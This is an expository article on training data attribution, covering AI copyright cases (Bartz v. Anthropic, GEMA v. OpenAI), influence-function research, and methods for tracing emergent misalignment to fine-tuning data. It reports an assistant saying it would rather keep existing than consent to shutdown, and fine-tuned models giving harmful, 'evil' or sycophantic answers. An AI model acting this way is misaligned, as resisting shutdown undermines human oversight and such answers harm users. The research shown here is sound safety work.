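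The more serious inequality is between listed and unlisted books. An author who registered too late gets nothing from the settlement, even if Anthropic downloaded the book from the same pirate library on the same day. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. The court answered that these authors keep their right to sue. It also defended the registration rule as practical, because timely registration is evidence of ownership and allows claims for statutory damages, so nobody has to prove these points book by book.

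Dividing each book's payment between author and publisher has caused more trouble than dividing the money between books. For most works, authors and publishers could choose a default equal split, but textbook authors didn't have this option. TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026), a guide from an association of textbook authors, reports that some publishers claimed 85 to 100% of the payment, though one of them, Macmillan, later agreed to 50% for educational works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the administrator extended the period for disputing claims from 30 to 60 days after widespread errors in them. Even a perfect attribution score wouldn't have helped, because it would measure a textbook's contribution to a model rather than the terms of its author's contract.

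Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people appealed the final approval. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website nevertheless announced a first round of payments for the week of 23 November 2026, and Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that authors received money that week. Payments for works still in dispute have to wait for a later round.

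The first instalment is about $2,203.56 per work, roughly 70% of the total, which implies a total of about $3,150. This is more than the $2,855 each work would get if the administrator subtracted the approved fees and costs from $1.5 billion and divided the rest among all 482,460 works. The total is probably higher because nobody claimed about 9% of the works, which leaves larger shares for the others, and because the fund earns interest. Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest. This was originally due in September 2027, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's stock market listing moved the deadline up to about 19 December 2026.

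### GEMA v. OpenAI: lyrics as evidence

The authors in the Bartz settlement gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying and training but kept their claims about outputs. Outputs were central to the German case, in which the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA got ChatGPT to return complete lyrics with very simple prompts, according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by SUISA, the Swiss music rights society.

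OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts and that their parameters reflect only what the models learned from the training data as a whole. It argued that users are responsible for outputs because they write the prompts. It also invoked the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected most of this defence. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, meaning that training had fixed the texts themselves in the parameters and not just information about them. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

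A rough calculation supports the court's reasoning about chance. If a model that had never seen a song could still guess each next word correctly half the time, a generous assumption, its chance of producing 100 correct words in a row would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million trillion trillion. For a four-word line, the chance would be 1 in 16, so a short match proves very little.

This reasoning is also a crude form of leave-one-out influence. If the real model is almost certain to return the 100 words, its log-likelihood differs by about 69 from that of a model trained without the lyrics, compared with 0.69 for a work that makes an output twice as likely. The difference is clearly enormous even without training the second model. But the calculation works only if every copy of the lyrics is removed, because popular lyrics appear on many websites and a model could still learn them from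 the remaining copies.

The test has other limits. If a chatbot can search the web, it may have looked up the lyrics, so the tester has to rule that out before concluding anything about the model's parameters. Failure to recite a text also isn't evidence that the developer left it out of the training data, because a model can learn from a novel that appeared once in its training data without being able to repeat a page of it.

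According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held that both the memorization and the output of the lyrics were reproductions under copyright law. The mining exception covered copies that OpenAI made while preparing training data, but not the training itself. *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* (Thyagarajan) reports that simple prompts didn't shift liability to the user. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

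The ruling isn't final. The case was pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in June 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The treatment of memorization is a natural target for the appeal. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the ruling mistakes AI training for copying. This disagreement is about what the law should call a copy, which a more accurate influence score wouldn't settle. Two lawyers could agree on exactly how a model produces a lyric and still disagree about whether its parameters contain a copy of it.

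### Why an influence score would be weak evidence

The Bartz settlement required proof that Anthropic had copied a work, and the German court required proof that a model could reproduce one. An influence score for a single work is poor evidence of either.

Calculating influence scores properly requires the model and its training data, but anyone with the training data can check for copying by searching it for the book. Without the training data, an expert could still put the book into the influence formula, which gives a number for any text, including text the model never saw. That number estimates what training on the book would do, so a high value doesn't show that anyone trained on it. Downloading a pirated book can also infringe copyright even if the book has no influence on the model.

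Searching for a source among millions of works can also produce far more false matches than true ones. Suppose a developer trained a music generator on a million songs, and five of them shaped a particular output. A test finds all five but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It flags about 1,005 songs, so a flagged song has only a 0.5% chance of being one of the five. A songwriter who also recognized their melody in the output would have a much better case, but most of the evidence would come from the melody rather than the test.

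Showing that a work influenced an output doesn't show that the output reproduces it, either. The experiment with pop songs found that a piece can affect an output without sounding like it, and copyright doesn't protect a general style. A judge can see that an output repeats three verses of a song by comparing the two texts, and a high influence score can't replace that resemblance when the output repeats nothing recognizable.

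### Where influence could matter in court

Influence estimates could be more useful after a court finds infringement and has to decide how much the infringer owes. Under American law, a copyright owner can claim actual losses and the infringer's profits instead of statutory damages. The owner has to connect the revenue to the infringement, and the infringer then has to prove what part of the profit came from other sources.

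Suppose a music service made $10 million from a model trained on a lot of licensed music and, illegally, on one label's catalogue. If an expert estimates that the catalogue accounts for 1% to 3% of the model's value, the label's share is $100,000 to $300,000. The court needs a specific sum, so the influence scores behind the estimate would have to be well calibrated. Since the infringer has to prove what the other music contributed, uncertainty would probably help the label.

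Retraining is also easier to justify for one lawsuit than for monthly royalties. If a label's claim were worth $50 million, the parties could afford to train several smaller models with and without its catalogue. This would give them measurements, though they would still argue about whether the results apply to the commercial model. Even with this method, the effect of a single song in a large training set would probably be indistinguishable from noise.

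Courts can often avoid measuring influence. German law allows damages based on what a reasonable licence would have cost, as well as on the owner's loss or the infringer's profit. GEMA already offers AI companies a licence, as it says in *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit*, so a court could start from the terms of that licence. The parties might dispute whether those terms reflect a market price, but they wouldn't need to know how strongly "Atemlos" influenced GPT-4.

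### The EU's summary of training content

The writers who sued Anthropic in the Bartz case learned the full extent of its downloads through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act makes some information about training data public without a lawsuit, by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by that date in 2025.

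Developers fill in the European Commission's template by naming large public datasets, describing other sources such as licensed data and user data, and explaining how they respected owners' refusals to allow data mining. For material scraped from the web, most developers have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, but not individual works. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed, so that it helps copyright owners enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets.

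A songwriter might find a lyrics website on a developer's list of scraped domains and have good reason to ask the developer about it. But a developer that scraped a million domains would have to name only 100,000 of them, so a small lyrics site could easily be missing. Even if the site were listed, the songwriter couldn't tell from the list whether the developer had kept a particular song after filtering, or whether the model could recite it.

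The summary also covers only the data used to train the model in question. Anthropic has said that it didn't train any commercial model on its copies of the pirated books. If that is accurate, a correct summary for Claude wouldn't mention them.

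## Tracing facts and grammar in a language model to its pretraining text

Researchers who have the whole training set can look for the sentences from which a model learned a particular fact. A list of scraped domains can show only where the developer got its text. Most of those sentences are in the data used for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text.

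*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models. It studied models at Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model tried before had 300 million. In one example, a user asked an assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would rather keep existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

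These passages are a plausible source for the reply, but Grosse and colleagues didn't retrain the model without them. They checked their estimates only against the effect of adjusting a finished model, and they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed. This may mean the model itself learns little from a fact stated in the opposite order.

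### Removing the text and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test with a known answer. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find with that property from the training data. Then they trained one model on all the data and another on the reduced set. If the first model prefers "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself" and the second doesn't, the first presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences. An influence function applied to the first model should then rank those sentences near the top.

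The models were the same type as GPT-2 and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and freely licensed text. To trace facts, the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

They tested three approximations of the influence function, which differ in how they treat curvature. GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients. TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of the training examples and the test sentences. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EKFAC, approximates the Hessian layer by layer and should come closest to the full formula.

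The baseline was BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same sentences even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

Each method ranked about 5 million sentences. The researchers subtracted a sentence's influence on the wrong version ("the boy hurt herself") from its influence on the right one. Both versions mention a boy and an injury, so the influence of those words largely cancels. The score was the share of the top ten sentences that had the property. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the results on grammar were:

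| Rule | Right and wrong version | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 12% | 20% | 30% |

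TrackStar did best on facts, but both entities in a fact appeared in at most 35% of its top ten sentences from the freely licensed text and 26% of those from Wikipedia.

These scores are far above chance. If 500 of 5 million sentences state a fact, a randomly chosen sentence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stating it. The scores are less impressive for an auditor, because about seven of the top ten sentences for a Wikipedia fact don't state it.

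Some of the percentages are also uncertain. The researchers scored only cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 33 sentence pairs for "anymore" and similar words, and 52 facts in the freely licensed text. They trained each model once, so they couldn't measure the effect of the random seed. In a manual check of their filter for word order in questions, 38% of the sentences it caught lacked the property it was meant to detect, and it missed 38% of those that had it. A method could therefore lose points for finding a sentence that the filter had missed.

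Subtracting the wrong version made little difference for facts and for two of the rules, but scores for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore" were much lower without the subtraction. Explaining why a chatbot gave a certain answer may therefore also require choosing another answer to compare it with.

### Where keyword search does better

BM25 scored 100% at finding reflexive pronouns. It matched the best influence function on word order in questions, but did worse on the other two rules and on both sets of facts.

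The keyword search was almost certain to get a perfect score, because the right and wrong versions differ only in a word such as "himself", and the researchers had searched for those same words to identify the sentences to remove. With "I'm not playing anymore", the versions differ in the word "not", so the search favours any sentence containing "not", and most of those don't contain "anymore".

The subtraction also hurt keyword search on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ranked a sentence that mentioned only France about as high as one that named both Paris and France. Its results improved substantially when it searched with only the correct sentence, as a normal keyword search would.

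Style is harder to find by keyword. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on old books, then had each generate text. They gave each model one extra training step on the examples an attribution method ranked highest and measured how much this changed the probability of the generated text.

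On Wikipedia, BM25's top example changed the probability by 159%, and the top example from the researchers' unlearning method changed it by 134%. On the books, BM25's top 20 examples changed it by 104%, and the unlearning method's top 20 changed it by 471%. The unlearning method's advantage on the books is plausible, since a sentence can imitate an author without repeating the author's words.

The extra training step favors keyword search, though, because training on a text that repeats the words of an output makes the output more likely, whether or not the model originally learned it from that text. Berdoz and colleagues also ran a better test, retraining the book model without the top-ranked examples. Removing the unlearning method's examples did the most damage, but they tried retraining for only four generated texts.

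### Facts that survive without their source

The results on facts make it harder to assign blame or credit. For every fact the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find that named both entities, such as Paris and France. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they removed every sentence that named it. On facts whose two entities had appeared together in at least ten sentences, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the freely licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

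Those small drops of 3 to 4 points are net figures that combine many losses with many gains. Of the 659 supported facts that the full Wikipedia model knew, the filtered model lost 261. It also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to competition between answers. With the sentences about Warsaw gone, for instance, the model is less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

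Chance probably also accounts for some of the losses and gains, because the two models were trained on their data in different orders. Training another model on the full data in a new order would show how many facts a model gains or loses when only the order changes.

Still, three in five known facts survived the removal of the text that most obviously taught them. The filter missed some unusual names and spellings, and a model could sometimes guess correctly from the test's fixed list of answers. A model can also combine hints. If one sentence places the Louvre in Paris and another calls it the largest museum in France, together they suggest a connection between Paris and France, though neither sentence names both.

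The most influential examples fit this explanation. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Others used a phrase like "capital of" about a different country. But the method probably selected some of these examples by mistake. About 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to a scaling step that gives very short texts extra weight.

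Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a mayor was convicted of fraud. The training text that influenced this claim might include a town website that names the mayor and a court report about somebody else. Blaming either publisher would be unfair because neither made the false claim, and their pages contain no mistake to correct. Credit could also be unfair, since a newspaper that reported a fact could earn less from it than a directory that mentions one of the names a thousand times. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

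### Does indirect text have a real effect?

Sentences that don't state a fact or show a rule could really be influential, or the method could be wrong about them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) settled this for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by removing such sentences and retraining.

They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they used EKFAC to rank the training sentences, set aside those that directly showed the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Then they trained a new model without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. As a comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

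Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

For five patterns, the researchers could also remove 60,000 sentences that showed the pattern directly, and this did less harm than removing the indirect ones. The comparison is uneven because they picked the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their high scores. For some patterns, the sentences labeled indirect also included direct examples. One test checks whether a model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches", and the filter counted sentences as direct only if they contained nouns from the test's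 own list. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" therefore counted as indirect, although it has a plural noun after "those".

Even so, this is good evidence that influence functions can find important text that a keyword search would miss. The removed sentences made up 2.5% of the training data, so the result applies to large groups and doesn't show that any single sentence had a noticeable effect. A separate retraining test would be needed to show that the sentences naming only Paris or only France taught the model a fact.

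### Why benchmarks disagree about the best method

TrackStar was the best influence function for facts in the controlled test, but in the Wikipedia experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, the training example it ranked highest changed the output's probability by only 4%, compared with 2% for a random example. Such contradictions are common. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the DATE-LM benchmark, in which no method was best at all three tasks of selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts.

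Benchmarks differ in data, questions and tasks all at once, so it is hard to tell why a method does well on one and poorly on another. Yu and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from their documents, so they knew the right answer to every attribution question.

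The first experiment varied the number of documents that taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, while EKFAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. The next experiment added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question, which reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the question and the right documents shared the function's unusual name.

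A benchmark with distinctive names and a lot of repetition will therefore favour keyword search. A low score on repeated facts isn't always a mistake, because interchangeable documents have little leave-one-out influence. But an auditor who wants to remove the fact still needs to find all 50 documents.

Yu and colleagues also found a technical reason for the failures. An influence function normally averages over every token in a document, but only a few tokens state the fact. Those are also the tokens that a well-trained model predicts confidently, and the usual loss gives them very little weight. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

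gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log(p / (1 − p)). For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p is 0.01. The word that answers the question can then count for a hundredth of what it would count for under the log-odds loss, while words the model finds hard to predict keep most of their weight.

The researchers tried switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the top tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The combination improved six methods by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across all settings.

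The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% before. For EKFAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Counting only the top tokens made little difference there, and it is hard to decide how many to count when the answers aren't known. All the invented facts had single-token answers, so it is unclear how well the changes would work for a long reply.

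### Choosing the method that gives the desired answer

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measured how closely 12 methods agree. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that compare the meaning of texts, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents from each dataset.

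Methods in the same family agreed much more than methods in different families. Rankings from gradients were almost unrelated to those from the text-comparison models. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Between families, only shared words and text comparison predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy.

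Even these figures may overstate the agreement. The prediction test fits a separate, possibly negative weight for each output, so two methods that ranked the documents in opposite orders would count as agreeing perfectly.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, suppose four unrelated methods each put a tenth of all documents in their top group. A document with no influence has a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance, or about 34%, of making at least one top group. If it does, its publisher could show a court that method's results, and the developer could show the results of a method that left it out. Agreeing on a method before anyone sees the scores would prevent this, although it wouldn't make the method accurate.

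When methods disagree, some may still be more accurate than others. Where retraining is feasible, it can show which one is right, as it did when Dai and colleagues compared EKFAC with keyword search.

### Searching for exact matches

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for passages that appear word for word in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds per reply.

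The tool is fast because it uses an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each token in the reply, the tool looks up the text that starts there. The longest match is always next to where that text would belong in the index, so each token needs only one lookup. The tool drops matches that run past the end of a sentence and keeps the longest and most unusual of the rest, about 23 for a typical reply of 450 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and uses BM25 to rank them by relevance to the whole conversation.

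In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found documents with the same words, and a user could open the original web page to check the claim. This step requires no estimation or calibration, because the words are either in the training data or not.

An exact match doesn't show why the model wrote the words. The model may have learned the date of the Space Needle from a hundred other pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues say users shouldn't treat the matching documents as the cause of the output or as evidence that it is true.

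*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by an OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The low share for the decision is unsurprising, since a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it. But the matches still show little about where the model got its moral views, which is probably what an auditor would want to know.

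Exact search also misses a source if the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a method that compares many small features. Each new name had broken the passage into short pieces that also occurred in many other files.

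The highlighted text can also mislead because OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, which can produce a passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data (*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026). If one document contains the first eight words of a sentence and another contains the last eight, a user may see a single highlighted sentence and think the model copied it. Anyone using the tool as evidence of copying would have to check the documents.

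The limit of ten documents per match would be a problem if the tool were used to decide payment. If 200 newspapers print the same agency report, the tool picks ten copies at random, so each newspaper has a 5% chance of appearing. A platform could easily list all 200, but it would still have to decide whether to pay the newspapers or the agency, and whether the model could have produced the same output without the report.

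## Finding the training data behind harmful behaviour

Searching the training data for exact matches can find the source of a sentence that a model copied, but a harmful answer may not repeat any of that data. If a chatbot starts giving reckless answers after a round of training, an auditor needs to find the examples that caused the change, which may be about an unrelated subject.

The standard test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field makes it behave badly in many others. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that even a small fine-tune can cause this, and that the danger can be hard to detect from the fine-tuning data alone.

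In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out burning oil. Another AI model rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as acceptable, but about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned. One explanation is that the model had learned to imitate harmful characters during pretraining, and that the bad advice strengthened this tendency in general.

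### Scoring a trait instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function estimates which training examples made a given answer more likely. Everything in the answer counts, including its topic and vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on a dataset containing extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended using a weapon and added remarks about identity verification, privacy and free speech law. The groups of training examples that the influence function ranked highest concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. These examples may have made some of the answer's words more likely, but they don't explain why the model recommended a weapon.

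Concept Influence replaces the sample answer's loss with a direction inside the model. As a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. If researchers average these lists over cruel answers and again over ordinary ones, the difference between the averages is a direction that represents cruelty. Multiplying a text's activations by this direction, number by number, and adding up the results shows how strongly the text activates the trait. The score of a training example m is then

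score = −(trait gradient × inverse Hessian × training gradient)

The trait gradient shows how the trait's activation would change with each parameter. It replaces the output gradient in the influence function, so a high score means that training on m strengthens the trait, whatever m is about.

Suppose, ignoring curvature, that a sample answer has a weight of 3 on its legal topic and 1 on cruelty. A harmless tax document with weights of 2 on the topic and 0 on cruelty scores 3 × 2 = 6, while cruel medical advice with weights of 0 and 3 scores 1 × 3 = 3. If the auditor scores by cruelty alone, the tax document gets 0 and the medical advice still gets 3. The real method still depends partly on the sample answers, because the trait gradient depends on the text the model is reading.

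Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. The traits were "evil" and sycophancy, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 100. The baselines were an EKFAC influence function and two shortcuts that use the trait direction without gradients. The first shortcut, Vector Filter, measures how strongly a training example activates the trait in the model before fine-tuning. The second, Projection Difference, subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer to the same prompt, because training on an example changes the model little if the model would already have answered that way.

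Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced Qwen's evil trait most on all four datasets. Fine-tuning on a small subset could also do more damage than fine-tuning on the full data. The whole code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while its most influential examples alone gave a score roughly ten times as high. But Projection Difference reduced Qwen's sycophancy most on two datasets. Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics dataset, where the harmful examples contain wrong sums but nothing that looks evil.

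Scoring 1,000 examples took about 19 minutes with the influence function and about the same with Concept Influence, not counting the time to calculate the inverse Hessian. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57 seconds.

The researchers also report that the top group of examples under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under the influence function. This ratio means little, because Concept Influence measures a change in activation and the influence function measures a change in loss.

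### Remove, retrain and measure

A ranking identifies training examples that may have caused the trait. To test it, the auditor removes or changes the top examples, repeats the fine-tuning from the same starting model and measures the trait again. The test needs a control in which the auditor removes the same number of examples at random, since training on less data can itself weaken a trait. It should also include questions that weren't used to produce the ranking.

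Retraining correlation measures how well a method's scores predict the effects of removing random groups of training examples, whereas this check measures the effect of removing the suspected examples themselves. A method with a mediocre correlation can therefore still be useful to an auditor if it ranks enough of the real causes near the top.

Paulo and colleagues ran the check with 12 retrainings per setting. Removing a random 20% of the bad career advice left the misalignment rate at about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. All the examples were bad advice, but some contributed much more to the misalignment than others, and some apparently diluted the effect of the rest. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

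The researchers couldn't explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those properties worked less well than selecting by influence score. The most influential examples also varied by model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes correlated negatively for the other two subjects. An auditor who ranks a private model's data with a public model may therefore miss many of the worst examples.

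### A missed group and a false accusation

Precision is the share of removed examples that contributed to the trait, and recall is the share of contributing examples that the auditor removed. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples, and 500 of them cause a model to give misaligned answers. The auditor removes the 1,000 top-ranked examples, which include 400 of the 500. The precision is 400/1,000, or 40%, and the recall is 400/500, or 80%. A random selection of 1,000 examples would include only about 50 of the 500.

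A precision of 40% is good enough to repair the model. The auditor threw away 600 harmless examples, only about 6% of the harmless data.

The 100 missed examples could matter more. If every bad example contributed equally and the effects added up, the misalignment rate would fall from 30% to 6%. But if 100 examples are enough to teach the trait, the rate will stay near 30%, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the 400 removed examples did not contribute. This danger is realistic, because Paulo and colleagues found that training on only 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, produced the full misalignment rate. An auditor who sees no improvement should therefore remove more of the list, and also train a model on only the suspected examples to see whether they can cause the trait.

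Wrongly blaming training examples is more serious when they can be traced to particular people. Suppose 200 of the 600 harmless examples came from one contractor, and the developer stops hiring that contractor. The retraining result doesn't justify this, because it shows only that the 1,000 examples together caused the trait. The developer could put the contractor's 200 examples back and retrain. If the trait doesn't return, those examples probably didn't cause it.

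Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, measured precision and recall in an experiment with known labels. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed 6,000 examples according to each of several rankings. Precision and recall are equal here because the number of examples removed matches the number of risky ones.

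| Ranking | Precision and recall | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| AI judge that reads each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EKFAC removed more of the bad advice than the ranking by activations, but left the model twice as misaligned. Whether an example is labelled as bad advice is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it causes misalignment. An auditor who checked only precision and recall would have picked EKFAC, the less effective of the two methods at reducing misalignment.

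The AI judge may have succeeded where WildGuard did poorly because the tasks differed. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so a method only had to tell good from bad. Paulo and colleagues' dataset contained only bad advice, and they removed a fifth of it, so a method had to identify the most damaging examples. When they mixed in good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and better than EKFAC did, but filtering by EKFAC was still at least as effective.

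### Following the training run backwards

Trajectory-based methods estimate influence by following the actual steps of a training run. MAGIC, a near-exact method by Ilyas and Engstrom, works backwards from the finished model. At each step, it calculates how much each example moved the parameters and how later steps amplified or reduced that effect.

A toy model shows the procedure. It is a single number that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards one example. The examples are 10 and then 4, so the number goes to 5 and then to 4.5. The second example moved it by −0.5. The first moved it by 5, but the second step halved that effect, so the first example's influence on the final number is 2.5. MAGIC predicts that the model would end at 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 without the first example and at 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 without the second, and both predictions are exactly right. Without either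 example, it predicts 4.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, but the true answer is 0, because an untrained model stays where it started. MAGIC's accuracy similarly falls when an auditor removes a large part of the data.

MAGIC also suits an audit of a model that has already misbehaved, because it estimates what that model's training run would have produced with different data, keeping the seed and data order fixed. Most attribution methods instead predict how a new model would behave on average over many random seeds.

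The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand are usually enough to ensure this, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps. This matters little for fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model.

Trajectory-based methods that need less compute make more approximations. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) sorts the errors in these methods by source. The largest correctable error comes from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most formulas assume SGD, a simple rule, but developers almost always use AdamW, which also takes earlier gradients into account. Correcting this for GPT-2 raised the correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73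 in one setting. MAGIC avoids this error because it works through the optimizer's actual updates.

Most of the remaining error comes from treating an example's effect as linear, as in the toy model. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Even with the corrected formula, the correlation for a Llama model with a billion parameters was only 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested, compared with 0.67 at the lowest. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little to the error. The researchers also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining, and its estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors.

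Even MAGIC can fail on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch in 30,518 steps. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the full run, this would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰, so 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

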